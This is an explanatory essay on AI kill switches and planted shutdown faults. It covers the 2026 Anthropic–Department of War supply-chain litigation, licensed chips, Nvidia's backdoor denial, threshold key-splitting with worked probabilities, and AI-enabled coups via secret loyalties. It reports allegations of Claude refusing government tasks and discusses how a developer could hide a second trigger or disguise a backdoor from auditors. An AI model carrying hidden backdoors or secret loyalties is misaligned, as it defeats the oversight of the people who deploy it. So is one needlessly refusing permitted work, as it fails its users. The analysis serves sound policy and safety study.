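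Even a perfectly readable machine would leave some room for deceit. The developer could show inspectors one copy and run another, or change the machine in the next update. The inspectors' own tools might be corrupt. A hospital, for example, would probably have to hire auditors, though it could ask several to work independently and compare their reports. Inspectors could confirm that only one key will halt the machine, but not what the key holder intends to do with it.

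### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's suspected power to disable its own AI system became a legal issue in 2026. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

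The government's case began with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In a court declaration on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

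Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public sector business, answered in his own declaration. He said that Anthropic only supplies the model and, once it is running on the department's systems, cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change the model, Anthropic must train a full replacement, which cloud companies and the department test before use. The company also could not enforce its two prohibitions by technical means, because they existed only in the contract. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company also told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models.

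The government offered no evidence to rebut this and changed its argument. In a second declaration, a week after his first, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and said real-time access to the deployed model was not the department's "true concern". The new argument resembles Thompson's. A customer can test the version it has, but must still trust whoever makes the next one, especially if nobody can read either version in full.

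On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the California court, ruled for Anthropic on one of the designations. The law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which she took to mean covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models, and that the government had conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She noted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The only objection specific to Anthropic was therefore "trust", and she held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

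Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. An army could reasonably have this concern even about a supplier it considered completely honest.

A federal appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument on 25 September and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the department's decision. He wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that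 these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

### What the appeals court found about a kill switch

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not reach the model after deployment. It therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had a remote kill switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas had suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

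Anthropic's good intentions did not help it, because the majority said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The conservative outlet RedState reports in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that Katsas called Anthropic's manipulation of the product a "certainty" because the company deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain uses.

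The majority also took the risk of accidental shutdowns seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A planted weakness triggered by accident could cause the same kind of failure.

There was little evidence about Claude's behaviour. Claude had refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found that the agency had been using the commercial model instead of the government version. She also found that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but that nobody had identified any attempt to stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

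The appeals court was more willing to defer to the government. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this law, like the one in California, requires malicious intent. At the hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

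On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed similar rulings before. Lin's order still blocks the designation she struck down.

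Neither court considered a planted shutdown fault, but their reasoning suggests how they might treat a supplier that used one. The fault would give the supplier the power that the government suspected but could not show. Under the majority's reading, a safety motive would probably be no defence. Under Lin's reading, a supplier that disclosed the fault would fare better, but a secret fault might look like the covert act she thought the law was meant to prevent.

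A supplier could also face conflicting demands. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most capable systems to keep the ability to halt them, while a military customer might reject any system its supplier could halt. One compromise would be to give the military the only trigger for its own copies. That would prevent the supplier from disrupting military operations, but nobody outside the military could stop those copies if they became dangerous or if commanders misused them.

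### Chips that need permission to run

A similar dispute concerns AI chips, except that the suspicious customer is a foreign government. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chip licences. Axios reports that versions of them already exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that every such chip included the mechanism.

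A licensed chip stops when a renewal message fails to arrive, rather than when it receives a stop command, as is usual. With a 30-day licence, a dangerous machine could run for up to 30 days after the issuer refused to renew it. A one-minute licence would stop the machine almost immediately, but would also stop every other chip that lost its connection for more than a minute. In either case, the issuer can stop a customer's work by not renewing the licence.

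In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained such a feature.

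In an August post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips have kill switches and said they should not have them. He argued that a switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people erase a lost phone remotely, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use it.

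Nvidia's denial is not proof, and the company had a commercial reason to make it because it wanted to keep selling chips in China. A Chinese buyer is in much the same position as someone using Thompson's compiler, because a chip's published description may not match its circuits. Reber's phone example also shows that customers may welcome an off switch they control but refuse the same switch if the supplier or a foreign government controls it.

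American bills on chip security have focused on location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify where they are. The original version did not require a remote off switch, although it required the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that build AI systems, so a chipmaker could comply with both bills as first written without adding a kill switch to its chips.

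### Splitting the key

Engineers can limit any one holder's power by splitting the secret key so that several people must cooperate to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 12 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The engineers pick a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 12, such as

y = 12 + 5x,

and give each holder one point on it: (1, 17), (2, 22) or (3, 27). Any two holders can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this exactly true.)

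If any five of nine holders should be able to recover the secret s, the engineers use a curve instead:

y = s + ax + bx<sup>2</sup> + cx<sup>3</sup> + dx<sup>4</sup>.

Five points determine the curve, while four leave every value of s equally possible.

Combining five shares creates a new risk, because whoever controls the computer that combines them gets the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this risk. Each holder uses a share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into one valid signature without anyone assembling the key. The machine then checks the halt command as it would any other signed message.

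Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning that they would misuse their share or let someone else use it, and that these chances are independent. Misuse requires at least five compromised holders. The chance of exactly five is

126 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.00083,

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five people from nine. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine gives about 0.00089, or 0.09 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single holder.

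The holders must also be available in an emergency. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, the group fails to act only if at least five are missing, which also has a probability of about 0.09 per cent. Other rules make one kind of failure less likely at the expense of the other:

| Holders needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
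| 1 of 9 | 61% | 0.0000001% |
| 3 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

The best rule depends on which failure would do more harm. If an unnecessary halt would only inconvenience people, while a missed one could be catastrophic, requiring three of the nine holders might be better than requiring five. A hospital might prefer a stricter rule. The chance that a holder is unavailable also depends on how quickly they must respond. If a halt command expires after five minutes, as in the earlier Harbour-3 example, far more than 10 per cent of holders might miss the deadline in the middle of the night.

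### When the holders share an employer or a government

The figure of 0.09 per cent depends on the holders failing independently, which people who work for the same organisation may not do. Suppose four of the nine work for the developer and will follow its orders, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer orders them to misuse their shares. It would then need only one of the other five holders. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is

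1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.41.

The overall chance of misuse is therefore about 0.1 × 0.41, or 4.1 per cent, roughly 46 times the original figure. If a fifth holder also works for the developer, the chance rises to at least 10 per cent, and the nine holders protect users no better than a single holder would.

Nine holders with nine different employers may still live under one government. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the government forces all of them to use their shares, the total chance of misuse rises to about 1.1 per cent, 12 times the original figure. A law that barred them from acting, or an outage at a communications company they all used, would also undermine the availability of all the holders at once. Designers should therefore count the independent organisations and governments behind the shares, as well as the people who hold them.

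An online forum post, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, proposes using shared custody in the opposite way. The machine would work only on encrypted data, and a quorum of custodians would have to cooperate to send it readable input or read its output. To stop it from doing anything useful, they would destroy enough of their shares. Under a five-of-nine rule, destroying five would leave four, too few to operate the machine. The stop would be permanent, even if the decision to stop was mistaken. The post acknowledges that the encryption would require an enormous amount of computation and that passing every question and answer through the custodians would be slow.

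One commenter objected that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would work nearly as well, and that someone could threaten enough of the custodians. The author replied that threats would be difficult if nobody knew who the custodians were. But anonymity would also keep the public from learning if four of them worked for the same company.

### Secret control and the seizure of power

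Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that advanced AI could help a small group seize power. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, any of whom could refuse. AI systems that did these people's work would remove an important check. One of the paper's main concerns is secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its users or the public but its makers designed it to advance the interests of a few people.

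A secret shutdown trigger would give its holders a narrower power, but it could still be useful in a coup. If AI systems ran an army's communications or protected a parliament's computers, the holders could halt those systems and leave their own running. Planting secret faults for safety could also make worse ones easier to hide. If an auditor found a hidden trigger, the developer could say it was the safety fault, and the auditor might be unable to check what else the trigger did.

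A trigger might also help people resist a coup. If a group inside a government used AI systems to seize power, key holders outside its control could halt those systems. The fault could therefore make a coup easier or harder, depending on who holds the key and whether they can act without the group's permission.

Supporters of a planted weakness can reply that public, shared custody would reduce the danger. With a signature lock, the developer could disclose the fault, publish the rules for using it and name the institutions that held shares of the trigger. These might include the developer, a regulator, a court and bodies in other countries. No employer or government would control enough shares to act alone. A small group that wanted to misuse it would then need help from institutions with different interests, any of which could refuse or warn the public.

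This would make the known trigger harder to abuse, although criminals and governments would know whom to bribe or threaten once the holders were named. It would not reveal a second trigger that the developer had kept for itself. Until inspectors can search a large trained network reliably, its users will have to trust the developer's claim that the published key is the only one.
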